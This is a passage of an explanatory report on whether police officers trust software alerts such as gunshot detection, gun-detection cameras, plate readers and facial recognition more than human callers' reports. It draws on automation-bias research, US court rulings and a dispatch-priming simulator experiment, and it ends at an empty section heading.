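# Do Police Officers Trust a Machine's Alert More Than a Caller's Report? The Evidence and the Safeguards

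## Machine alerts, human callers and the question of trust

Police officers have long acted on reports from other people, such as a resident who phones to say that a man in a car park has a gun. In many places they now also act on software alerts, which are sent when a security camera system detects the shape of a pistol, street microphones pick up a bang, or a roadside reader matches a number plate to a list of stolen cars. The message that reaches the officer can look much the same either way. Do officers check it less when it comes from software than when it comes from a caller?

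The worry is that officers treat a software alert as true until something shows it to be false. The argument is that officers keep some doubt about callers because they know callers misjudge things and sometimes lie, but lose that doubt with a machine because it cannot hold a grudge or panic. This is plausible but not obviously true. *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022) starts from the observation that people, including police officers, rarely comply perfectly with anything, and that they use machines in ways the designers did not plan.

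### The systems

A machine-generated recommendation is any software output about where a responder should go, whom they should stop or what they should expect. Police receive these recommendations from five kinds of system.

- Gun detection software scans live video from ordinary security cameras for visible firearms; Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) puts the number of US school buildings with some form of AI weapons detection, very roughly, in the hundreds.
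- Gunshot detection uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood to pick out gunfire and locate it.
- Number plate readers photograph passing vehicles and compare the plates with a list.
- Facial recognition compares a face in an image with stored faces and returns a match, which means only that two images are similar enough to pass a set threshold.
- Risk scores put a number on how likely a person or a place is to be involved in future trouble.

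An alert is a message from software that it has detected something, such as a gun, a gunshot or a license plate on a watch list. A risk score is a forecast, and this difference affects how people respond to it.

### A report from a caller

When the resident phones about the man in the car park, a call-taker asks where he is, what he looks like, what exactly the caller saw and whether the caller can still see him. The call-taker types a summary and picks a category for the incident. A dispatcher reads the entry, chooses a unit and passes on a shortened version by radio or to a screen in the police car.

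The main advantage of a caller's report is that it comes through a conversation. The caller can express doubt ("it might have been a phone") and look again if the call-taker asks. A caller can also volunteer details nobody asked about, such as that the man is laughing with friends or has just threatened someone. But the caller may be frightened, prejudiced or malicious, and most callers are strangers to the call-taker, so nobody knows how often a particular caller is right.

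Much of what a call-taker learns from talking to a caller can be lost before it reaches the officer. The form has no field for a hesitant voice, and a call-taker who hears "I think he's got a gun" may type "man with a gun", so the officer reads a more certain claim than the caller made.

### A report from a machine

ShotSpotter, the gunshot detection system that Chicago contracted for in 2018, is an example of the other route, and Joh describes its stages. Acoustic sensors around the city pick up a loud noise and send it to the company. Machine learning software classifies the sound. A human analyst at the company then confirms or rejects it, to weed out fireworks and similar noises, and a confirmed alert goes to the police department within about a minute. In Chicago, the alert appeared in an application open to the city's emergency communications staff, police analysts and on-duty officers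 who had it on their work phones. An officer could therefore learn of a gunshot on a phone, without hearing from a dispatcher.

Lungo and Johnson explain in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* that the software in the middle of this chain commonly produces a score rather than a yes or no, and engineers set a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real guns but also flags more harmless objects, such as umbrellas, and raising it has the opposite effect. Vendors or agencies choose the setting, usually out of public view. Once an alert goes out, people focus on how to respond, and, in Lungo and Johnson's words, "the uncertainty that produced it gets lost on the way".

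Restoring the score would not entirely fix this, because a confidence score is easy to misread. In an invented example, gun detection software examines ten million images, one of which contains a gun, and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 images without a gun. It will produce about 100 false alerts and, if it catches the gun, one true alert. An officer who hears that the software errs once in 100,000 images may conclude that an alert is almost certainly right, when about 99 in 100 alerts are wrong. The officer needs to know the software's precision, the share of its alerts that are right, which depends heavily on how rare real guns are.

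A person may review an alert before it reaches the police, to decide whether it is credible enough to act on. This step is usually called adjudication. At ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company that sells gun detection to schools, analysts in the company's own monitoring centre look at the footage before anyone tells the school or the police, according to Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. Elsewhere, the customer's staff review the alerts. Omnilert, a competitor, advertises in a press release that its monitoring service can verify a detection "in as little as three seconds", though some people may not consider so quick a check to be verification. Joh notes that number plate readers and facial recognition need no human intervention to produce their matches.

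Machine alerts supply details that callers seldom can, such as an exact time and place and, from cameras, an image. Omnilert's product sends stills and a short video clip with its alerts, so dispatchers and officers can judge the object for themselves. A microphone gives no such information about who fired or why. A 2021 review by Chicago's Inspector General, which Joh discusses, cited the risk that officers responding to gunshot detection alerts arrive with "little contextual information" about what they will find.

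No one can ask the software how it knows, or get it to look again with a particular doubt in mind, but people can test it in advance on a scale that is impossible with callers. Joh cites a 1999 field trial in Redwood City, with funding from the US Justice Department, in which ShotSpotter detected nearly 80 per cent of test shots. A trial like that measures how much gunfire the system misses, but not how often fireworks set it off. Officers on patrol may never see the results. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), a paper on automation in policing, argues that even the best-understood technology remains a black box to most of the people who use it.

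*Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* also contrasts "retail bias" with "wholesale bias", a distinction that fits callers and machines well. A prejudiced caller distorts one report, while a fault in a classifier distorts every report from the cameras that run it, in the same direction each time. Because the fault is consistent, however, an auditor can find it.

Machine alerts and callers' reports both reach officers as short messages, which may or may not carry a source label identifying who or what made the original report. An officer cannot trust a machine more than a caller without knowing that a machine was involved, and that information can be lost along the way. This may have happened in Baltimore County in October 2025, when word of a cancelled camera alert about a teenager with a crisp packet reached police by telephone. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025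 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the first officer responded to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon".

### Following too much, too little, or only when it suits

Critics of police software fear what researchers call automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or failing to look beyond it, when other available information shows the output to be wrong. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". Under the first definition, an officer who acts on a false alert shows automation bias only if they missed or dismissed available information that contradicted it. If there was no such information, the software has failed, but the officer may not have.

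Automation bias comes in two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a plate reader flags a red hatchback as stolen and the officer orders the driver out at gunpoint, even though the listed car is a blue van. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a guard stops watching the monitors because the gun detection software is running. People sometimes confuse an omission error with a miss by the machine, such as the one at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The school's Omnilert system was active when a student opened fire, but it did not detect his gun because, as Undark reports, he never showed it to a camera running the software. This would have become a human omission error only if someone had taken the lack of an alert as reassurance and missed other warning signs.

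Worries about police conduct mostly concern commission errors, because these put innocent people in handcuffs. But omission errors should be considered alongside them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) draws on earlier research to argue that automated systems may replace one type of error with another without reducing the total.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) says that it often sets in after people have seen the machine make mistakes. An officer who has driven to twenty gunshot alerts and found a quiet street each time may well dismiss the next one. This is aversion only if the alerts really are better than the officer's own guess, which the officer could reasonably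 doubt after that experience.

Which of the two tendencies should one expect from police? De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a useful clue. Most research on automation bias has looked at diagnostic tasks, where a fact exists that a person could in principle find out, such as whether an engine is failing. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly looked at forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where any adviser is bound to be wrong some of the time. A gun alert or a plate match is diagnostic; a risk score is a forecast. So it would be no surprise if the same officer deferred to the camera and ignored the score, and evidence about one should not stand in for evidence about the other. (This is an extrapolation from cockpits and courtrooms, and it may not survive contact with patrol work.)

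Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believed and ignoring it when it does not. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on US pretrial decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Selective adherence would produce a pattern like that, though other causes could too. It is also easy to miss in averages, because officers who accept every alert about one neighbourhood and dismiss every alert about another will seem to exercise balanced judgment overall.

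### Why people might stop checking

The oldest explanation is limited attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concludes that people monitor automation badly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that automation bias draws on similar attentional processes. Both experts and novices show this bias, and the review holds that training and instructions do not prevent it. An officer who is driving fast, listening to the radio and reading a screen is in a situation much like the one the review describes. Joh draws a similar conclusion from social psychology, which calls people "cognitive misers" because they save mental effort wherever they can.

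The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice from a machine: they overlook the signs of error, or they believe the machine knows better. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when correction took extra effort or when they held favourable views of AI. Someone who misses a sign of error and someone who notices it but defers to the machine will make the same mistake, but a more conspicuous warning might help only the first.

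Time pressure gives people a reason to skip a check even when they think of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues list it, along with complex tasks, among the factors that may increase over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, suggests that the need for speed could lead military officers to hand decisions to software even when they know it introduces errors. Police officers on their way to a reported gun are under comparable pressure, which may explain why they check too little. But a caller's report of a gun produces the same hurry, so urgency cannot by itself explain why officers would check a machine's alert less than a caller's report.

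Diffused responsibility might explain that difference. An alert that has passed through a classifier, a company analyst and a dispatcher seems to have been checked, and each person in the chain can assume that someone else checked it. The evidence for this explanation is more indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that holding people socially accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias. This is consistent with blurred responsibility contributing to the bias, but it does not show that this happens in a police dispatch chain.

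None of these pressures makes over-reliance inevitable. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers hear the caller's allegation and also see a computed risk score from 1 to 20. When a technical fault produced wrong scores for a time, workers followed the recommendation less often in the cases where the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. However, they had the caller's account and the family's records in front of them, and an officer two minutes away from the site of a gunshot alert usually has neither.

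### When more trust is the right amount

Officers who trust a machine's alert more than a caller's report are making a mistake only if their trust exceeds the machine's reliability. In a 1997 paper whose terms are still widely used, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a medical review, similarly argues that appropriate reliance comes from understanding what a system can and cannot do, not from raising trust across the board.

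Comparing officers' trust in machines with their trust in callers cannot show whether they trust machines too much unless we also know how often each source is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plate reader's alerts are right 90 per cent of the time and callers' reports about stolen cars are right 60 per cent of the time. An officer who is 90 per cent confident in the plate reader and 60 per cent confident in the caller trusts the machine much more, and is right to do so. Now suppose that a gun detection camera is right 30 per cent of the time, that callers who report guns are right 60 per cent of the time, and that an officer is 60 per cent confident in both. This officer relies on the camera far too much, despite trusting it no more than the caller.

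Officers whose trust in alerts is well calibrated on average still need to check each one. If nine in ten alerts are right, the tenth still involves a driver whose papers match the car, and an officer who ignores those papers shows automation bias, however well founded the officer's general confidence is. Highly reliable systems may make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Most checks of a highly reliable system find nothing, so checking feels like wasted effort. Researchers therefore measure complacency against a benchmark. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes it as monitoring below a normative rate, with failures as the result. Someone has to set that rate, and it should presumably be higher for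 a report that could lead police to point a gun at a teenager than for one that could lead to a misfiled form.

Responding to a report is also different from believing it. Sending a car to an alert that is right one time in ten can be reasonable, because that one time matters a great deal. Officers who presume the alert is correct act on it when they arrive, without first watching for a moment, asking a question or looking at the picture.

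### What each kind of evidence can show

In a direct test, researchers would give working officers identical reports of equal and known reliability, tell half the officers that the reports came from a caller and the other half that they came from software, and count the checks the officers made before acting. Most evidence falls short of that.

Court rulings establish what an officer may lawfully do on the basis of a call or an alert, and they record judges' reasons for treating the two differently, but they are poor evidence of what the officer was thinking. Experiments come closest to the ideal because they can hold the message constant and vary the source. However, participants respond to a screen without facing physical danger, and often they are not police officers; *What is Human in Judgment?* uses cadets as a proxy even for serving military officers. Observers who accompany the police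 see decisions made under real pressure, but they usually lack a matching set of callers' reports for comparison.

Alert records and audits provide the reliability figures needed to judge whether officers trust alerts too much, but they do not measure how much officers believe the alerts. Individual cases can show exactly where in the chain a doubt was lost. However, they become known mainly because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often this happens. Written procedures show which checks agencies want their staff to make, but compliance records or observation are needed to find out whether staff make them.

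## How courts weigh a caller's report and a machine's alert

American judges have mostly applied to gunshot alerts the rules they had developed over decades for informants of doubtful reliability. Those rules come from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To stop someone briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher threshold. If the officer didn't meet the required standard, a defendant can ask a judge to suppress the evidence, which keeps it out of the trial, and a person whom police wrongly detained can sue for damages. In both kinds of case, the judge has to decide how much weight the original report deserved.

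### Knowledge and honesty

Until 1983, judges asked how an informant knew what they reported (the "basis of knowledge") and why anyone should believe them (their "veracity"). A tip needed adequate support on both points, which anonymous tips rarely had.

The Supreme Court relaxed this in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police in an Illinois suburb had received an anonymous letter claiming that a local couple dealt in drugs, and that the wife would soon drive to Florida and the husband would fly down and drive the car back loaded with drugs. The writer didn't explain how they knew this. But investigators found that the husband had flown to Florida and started driving north the next morning, and the Court held that the letter and the trip together justified a search warrant. Judges should now weigh the "totality of the circumstances", so a strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer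 to the other.

*Alabama v. White* (1990) applied the same approach to brief stops. An anonymous caller said that a woman would leave a certain flat at a certain time, in a brown estate car with a broken tail light, and drive to a named motel with cocaine. Officers watched her do most of this and stopped her just short of the motel. The Court called it a close case but upheld the stop, largely because the caller had predicted where she would go, which someone who had merely seen her parked car probably wouldn't have known.

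In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an anonymous tip about a gun did not justify a search. The caller told police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three black males there, including a 15-year-old in a plaid shirt. They saw no gun and nothing threatening, but they searched the boy and found a gun. The description was accurate, so the caller could evidently see the boy, but nothing in the tip showed that the caller knew about the gun. The Court refused to make an exception for firearms because anyone could then have an enemy searched by making a phone call.

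Fourteen years later, however, the Supreme Court upheld a stop based on a caller's report, by five votes to four. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), a driver called the emergency number to say that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and gave its number plate. Officers found the truck within about twenty minutes, followed it for five, saw no bad driving and stopped it. The majority reasoned that the caller had seen the danger herself and reported it at once, and that the emergency system records and traces calls, which makes lying risky. The four dissenters doubted that callers know about the recording and tracing, and they thought five minutes of faultless driving should have counted against the tip.

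A gunshot alert doesn't fit these cases well. The concern about malice in *J.L.* doesn't apply to a sensor, and an alert is as prompt and traceable as the call in *Navarette*. But tracing a call only deters lies and doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and the main risk with a microphone is that a firework will be mistaken for a gun. An alert also contains no prediction that an officer can watch come true.

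### The drug dog as a rival model

Courts can also treat a machine's alert like a trained dog's. *Florida v. Harris* (2013) concerned Aldo, a police dog that signalled drugs at the door of a truck. The search turned up ingredients for making methamphetamine but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. He later signalled at the same truck, and officers found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court had required prosecutors to produce the dog's field record, including its failures. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and preferred controlled tests, in which the testers know where they hid the drugs.

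The court reasoned that field records mislead. If a dog misses drugs in a car, nobody finds out, and a dog that signals at a car with no drugs in it may have smelled drugs that were there an hour earlier. If a genuine organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test, a judge may presume that its signal is probable cause, unless the defence produces evidence to the contrary.

For a machine, this model is stricter than the informant model at first and more lenient afterwards. An untested detector's alert carries little weight, but once the detector has passed testing, a single alert can justify a search, whereas an anonymous caller's report needs fresh support each time. That leniency would be risky for a system that monitors a whole city. Aldo sniffed a truck that an officer had already stopped, with a nervous driver and an open beer can in view. A microphone picks up every bang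 in the neighbourhood. As with the ten million camera images in the earlier example, an officer could not work out from a controlled test how often the alerts are right without some estimate of how rare real gunfire is.

### The only car on North Ellis Street

In 2020, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, had to decide how to treat gunshot alerts in *United States v. Rickmon* (full opinion on FindLaw). At 4.40 a.m. one day in July 2018, Officer Travis Ellefritz's computer showed a ShotSpotter alert for two shots on North Ellis Street, a two-block dead end in Peoria. While he drove there, the dispatcher repeated the alert over the radio and then announced a second one, for three more shots. The dispatcher also passed on an emergency caller's report that several cars were leaving and a black man had run north.

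Ellefritz arrived first, about five minutes after the initial alert. He saw one pair of headlights coming towards him, swung into the oncoming lane and shouted at the car to stop. The people inside pointed back at a crowd of 15 to 20 people about 300 feet away and yelled that "they" were down there. One passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had been shot in the leg. There was a pistol under his seat, which he could not legally possess because of his criminal record, and he was sentenced to 75 months in prison. He appealed, arguing that Ellefritz had no reason to stop that particular car.

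Two of the three judges upheld the stop. They agreed with Rickmon that an alert is not comparable to an eyewitness or a known informant, and called it "analogous to an anonymous tipster". They questioned whether one alert alone would amount to reasonable suspicion, but reasoned that here the emergency call had independently confirmed the alerts. They also considered the danger of a shooting, the short time and distance, the empty road at that hour and Ellefritz's experience of answering reports of gunfire on those blocks.

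ShotSpotter differs from an anonymous tipster in that its past accuracy could be checked. Courts distrust anonymous callers because nobody can look up how often they have been right. ShotSpotter is a named supplier that regularly sends alerts to the same police department, so the department could track how many are correct. Peoria had apparently not done so. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the record contained nothing on how often the city received incorrect alerts. A police witness was available for questioning about the system's accuracy, but Rickmon chose not to pursue the issue. The judges therefore left reliability to be decided in a later case where an officer has only a single alert, though they mentioned that Nebraska's highest court had found the technology reliable in 2014.

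The judges treated the alert like a report from an unknown caller because they had no better information about it. That is a sensible default but a poor permanent rule, since it would give the same weight to a system that is right nine times in ten as to one that is right one time in ten.

The dissenting judge accepted that someone had probably fired a gun, but objected that almost nothing connected the gunfire to this car. No one had described a vehicle, and the only person described was on foot. The gunman could have gone into a house or across the grass to a car park, and plenty of people drive at a quarter to five on a Sunday morning, including bakers, shift workers and guests leaving late parties. Ellefritz had admitted that he would have stopped any car he saw on the street.

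This seems to me the harder problem for the majority to answer, and better data on the sensors would not solve it.

The caller in *J.L.* picked out a person but gave police no reason to believe there was a crime, whereas the Peoria alerts gave them reason to believe there had been gunfire but didn't point to anyone. The emergency call in Peoria made the gunfire more certain, but it gave police no more reason to suspect the car. An officer who hears that a report has "confirmation" can easily miss that difference.

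According to a footnote in the opinion, another caller had reported "a bunch of gunfire" and five cars heading north, but the dispatcher never told the officers. The government wanted to rely on that call, and the judges refused because a stop has to rest on what the officer knew at the time. For anyone who designs a dispatch system, this means a caller's details can help justify a stop only if they reach the officer beforehand.

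### The case for giving an alert no weight

The sharpest criticism of the tipster comparison came the following year in *Commonwealth v. Ford*, a Massachusetts appeal. *Brief for Amici Curiae Roderick & Solange MacArthur Justice Center* (Manes, Van Brunt and colleagues, 2021) is advocacy for the defendant, Lincoln Ford, written on behalf of two organisations that campaign against wrongful convictions and faulty policing methods. According to the brief, all parties agreed that a ShotSpotter alert could never justify a stop on its own, but they disputed whether it should count for anything when an officer also had other grounds.

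They first compared ShotSpotter to a drug dog. Police calibrate speed guns, and a Texas court had refused to accept a laser speed gun's reading as probable cause without evidence that the device worked. They wrote that nobody had published a controlled test of how often ShotSpotter mistakes other loud noises for gunfire. The company's accuracy figures counted every alert as correct unless a police customer chose to report an error. Its human reviewers could also send an alert for a sound that the software had classified as something other than gunfire. The company kept the reviewers' guidelines secret, so a defendant had little to challenge.

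This argument relies on *Harris* for more than the ruling supports. The Supreme Court called controlled testing the better measure of reliability and said it could be enough, but it also rejected fixed checklists. The case also concerned whether a dog's signal could justify a search, which requires probable cause. An untested alert might still contribute to reasonable suspicion, which is a lower threshold. The point about secrecy is stronger, because *Harris* depends on the defence being able to challenge the test.

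Manes and colleagues also argued that an alert gives an officer less to check than a caller does. It includes no description of a suspect or vehicle and no account of what happened. It gives only the approximate location of a sound, and people have had several minutes to come and go by the time police arrive. They added that Chicago's Inspector General had found no evidence of a gun crime after about nine in ten alerts, and that a court would dismiss a human informant with that record.

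*Harris* contains a reply to that last comparison. An empty street does not prove that the alert was false, just as a car without drugs does not prove that the dog was wrong, because the shooter may have driven away before police arrived. But this reply defends only the sensor's accuracy, and it makes little difference to the person police stop whether the gunman left or never existed.

The brief's remaining argument is the most relevant to officers' trust. Manes and colleagues claimed that alerts prime officers to see danger, so that they read innocent behaviour as confirmation. They expected the effect to be especially strong because the app shows a pin on a street map and a count of shots, but not the reviewer's judgement. They cited general research on confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information to fit existing beliefs, and the Inspector General's review of a sample of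 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter. In 13.9 per cent of those stops, officers had given the frequency of past alerts in the area as one of their grounds for suspicion.

That figure shows officers using old alerts to justify new stops, which is worrying if many of the alerts were false. It is weaker evidence that alerts prime officers to expect danger, because officers write these reports afterwards, with a possible court hearing in mind, and may list whatever they think a judge will accept. More importantly, a caller who reports gunfire also gives officers reason to expect danger. Nothing in the brief compares the effects of alerts and calls, so the claim that alerts prime officers more remains a plausible guess.

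Massachusetts courts kept the older test of an informant's basis of knowledge and veracity, which the US Supreme Court had relaxed in *Gates*. Manes and colleagues adapted it for a machine, so that basis of knowledge becomes the quality of the recordings and veracity becomes whether the system interprets them correctly. This test is stricter than the tipster comparison because a good recording cannot make up for poor classification.

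### A misread number plate

Number plate readers raise a simpler problem, because an officer can usually check the alert by looking. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a camera on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's plate late one night in 2009. The crew could not make out the plate in the blurry photograph, so they radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. The stolen vehicle was a grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

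A sergeant who had heard the radio traffic pulled up behind Green at a red light. He could have read the whole plate but did not. Officers ordered her out at gunpoint and handcuffed her before anyone noticed the mistake.

The trial judge ruled for the city without a trial, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reversed. The department trained its officers that a hit did not by itself justify a stop, and a jury could find that the sergeant acted unreasonably by not checking. He argued that he could rely on the camera crew. The case illustrates the diffused responsibility described earlier, because the camera crew, the dispatcher and the sergeant each handled the number and none of them compared it with the car.

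The dispatcher's check could not have caught the camera's misreading, because it compared the misread number with the same list that had produced the hit. It did confirm that the police database listed that number as stolen, but only someone looking at the Lexus could have caught the error.

### The detective's "investigative tools"

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky addressed how police move from a machine's output to an arrest. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account from the legal news site Diario Judicial, a man tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, in August 2024. He used a false driving licence and left when the cashier refused. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the security video through facial recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name.

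Osorio lived in Nebraska. Judging by the images in the court file, he and the man at the bank were both black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, haircuts, features and complexions differed. Kilmer nevertheless swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools", compared it with the video and concluded that the men matched. A court issued a warrant, and police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025. He spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case that May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska on the day in question.

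Osorio sued. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to rule for him on the written claims alone, but Meredith refused. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

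A warrant normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest, but not if the officer obtained the warrant through knowingly or recklessly misleading statements and the rest of the application would not have justified an arrest. Meredith found that, apart from the "investigative tools" and the claimed match, Kilmer's complaint described the crime but contained nothing connecting Osorio to it. Under the department's own policy, a facial recognition match was a lead that needed further investigation. In the judge's view, the policy had put the detective on notice of this, and he had withheld this from the court that issued the warrant.

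By writing "investigative tools," Kilmer had removed what this report calls the source label. A judge who reads "facial recognition software suggested this man" can ask what other evidence the detective has, but the vaguer phrase gives the judge no reason to ask.

Kilmer also relied on an earlier ruling that an officer does not make an unlawful arrest merely by failing to verify information. Meredith distinguished that ruling partly because the information in that case had come from an FBI file. Diario Judicial reports that he reasoned that failing to verify the FBI's work is materially different from doing nothing to corroborate the output of AI. This is as direct a judicial comparison of human and machine sources as the subject offers, and it gives officers less room to rely on the machine. Meredith's distinction rests on how much an officer may take for granted about an institution's work,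 not on a comparison of error rates, and an FBI file can contain mistakes too.

The remaining obstacle was qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer pointed out that Osorio had cited no case about relying solely on facial recognition. Meredith thought existing rulings on unreliable evidence and misleading statements were enough, and that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem without them. He imagined a detective who uses a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, to check each passer-by on a street, then seeks a warrant for the first person it picks. He allowed that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought that trusting it without question was not very different in principle.

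The comparison leaves out the difficult case, in which a detective looks at the software's candidate, honestly thinks the face is the same and asks for a warrant. The detective's opinion hardly corroborates the match, because the software chose the photograph for its resemblance to the suspect, and the detective should expect to see that resemblance even when the man in it is innocent. Independent support could come from a bank record or a phone location that places him in Kentucky. Meredith did not have to settle whether the detective's opinion was enough, because Osorio alleged that Kilmer had exercised no independent judgement at all.

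At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The exchange of evidence may show that Kilmer did more than Osorio alleges, and Meredith left open the possibility that the detective could then regain immunity. Meredith's decision does not bind other judges.

A defendant can contest a facial recognition match only if someone discloses it. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously required the state to disclose any use of facial recognition in a criminal investigation, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that had filed a brief in the case. The rule helps defendants after they are charged, but it does not get this information to the judge who signs the warrant.

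### Where the law does presume that a record is right

None of these rulings presumes that a new alert is reliable. Courts accept records much more readily. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld officers' stop of a man because another police department had issued a "wanted" flyer for him, although the officers did not know the evidence behind it. Officers may rely on such a flyer as long as the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion.

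In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested Bennie Dean Herring because an Alabama county database showed an active warrant that officials had withdrawn months earlier. A clerk discovered the error within about fifteen minutes, but by then officers had searched him and found drugs and a gun. The Court ruled five to four that the prosecution could use the evidence because the mistake was isolated carelessness. It suggested that reckless record-keeping would be treated differently. The decision removed one of the penalties for acting on a database error of this kind.

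*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) comes closer to a presumption of correctness and sets a proper limit on it. A deputy looked up a truck's plate, learned that the owner had lost his licence and stopped the truck on the assumption that the owner was driving. The Court approved the stop but added that contrary facts could defeat the assumption, so an officer may start by trusting the record but has to keep looking for such facts. For example, if the officer knew that the owner was in his sixties and saw a driver in her twenties, the suspicion would disappear.

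Massachusetts courts go further for vehicle records. They presume that the state's motor vehicle database is reliable because of the way officials create the records. Manes and colleagues describe this as the only exception to the questions the state's courts usually ask about an informant, and they insist that it doesn't cover gunshot alerts. It only partly covers number plate alerts, as Green's case illustrates. The record of the stolen truck was accurate, but the camera misread her plate, and no official had vouched for that reading.

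England has a broader rule, under which courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. The defence must now find a fault in a system that somebody else controls. Hundreds of people who ran local post offices faced this difficulty when the Post Office prosecuted them over shortfalls shown by its faulty Horizon accounting software. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on whether to change the rule. The presumption governs how courts treat computer evidence at trial, and does not permit a constable to stop a driver because a camera flagged a car.

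### What an officer may do and what an officer does

The rulings are weak evidence of how cautious officers are, because a judge asks whether the known facts would have justified a reasonable officer in making the stop and does not need to find out what the actual officer believed. The ruling would have been the same whether Ellefritz was certain that the alerts were right or only thought them worth checking.

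The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A defendant asks a court to suppress evidence only when officers have found some, so a stop that turned up nothing usually produces no judgment unless the person sues. Even when testimony reveals how an officer thought, it doesn't show how he would have weighed an alert against a caller's report. Ellefritz said that he would have stopped any car on North Ellis Street, but he had heard about both an emergency call and two alerts. Nobody asked him what he would have done with only the call or only the alerts.

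## Experiments on how officers use information from human callers

Unlike judges, researchers can show many officers the same scene and change only what the officers have heard about it. They have done this with ordinary dispatch messages. The results matter here because the worry about machine alerts assumes that officers treat a caller's report with caution.

### The man with the phone

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, ran the central experiment, published as *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). Josh Kelety reported in the Inlander (2020) that 306 serving officers from 18 agencies took part. Each officer had a laser gun, faced a large screen and listened to a recorded dispatch call about a possible trespass, with a description of the man. One group heard nothing more, a second heard an update that he "appeared to be holding a gun",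 and a third heard that he "appeared to be talking on a cellphone". Taylor also chose at random whether the man in the video would pull a gun or a phone from his pocket.

According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), 28 per cent of the officers who had heard no update shot the man when he quickly drew a phone. Of those who had heard about a gun, 62 per cent shot him, compared with 6 per cent of those who had heard about a phone.

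Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, although the true effects could be a good deal larger or smaller than the reported figures. If the 306 officers were split evenly across the three messages and two videos, each combination had about 51 officers. The gap between 28 and 62 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and the gap between 28 and 6 per cent a margin of about 14.

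More than a quarter of the officers who received no update shot a man who was holding a phone, so officers can make this mistake without a false report. In *A Reasonable Officer*, a simulator study of stress and training, about one participant in five shot a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone while saying they were filming.

The 6 per cent figure is at least as interesting as the 62, because it shows that Taylor's officers believed reassuring news as well as alarming news. Mistaken shootings fell by nearly four-fifths when officers received the phone message. Other researchers had suggested that officers always err on the side of their own safety. If that were true, the message should have made little difference, because officers would have kept treating the man as possibly armed.

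These results don't prove that the officers trusted the dispatcher too much. If dispatchers are usually right about guns, an officer who has just been told about one has good reason to interpret a fast movement differently. In the simulator, the message didn't predict what the man would draw, because Taylor had picked the video at random, but the officers couldn't have known that.

The false update was also hedged. Officers heard that the man "appeared" to be holding a gun, and most still shot him. Taylor had no group that heard the flat claim "he is holding a gun", so we can't tell whether the hedge reduced shootings a little or not at all.

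### What the message changes

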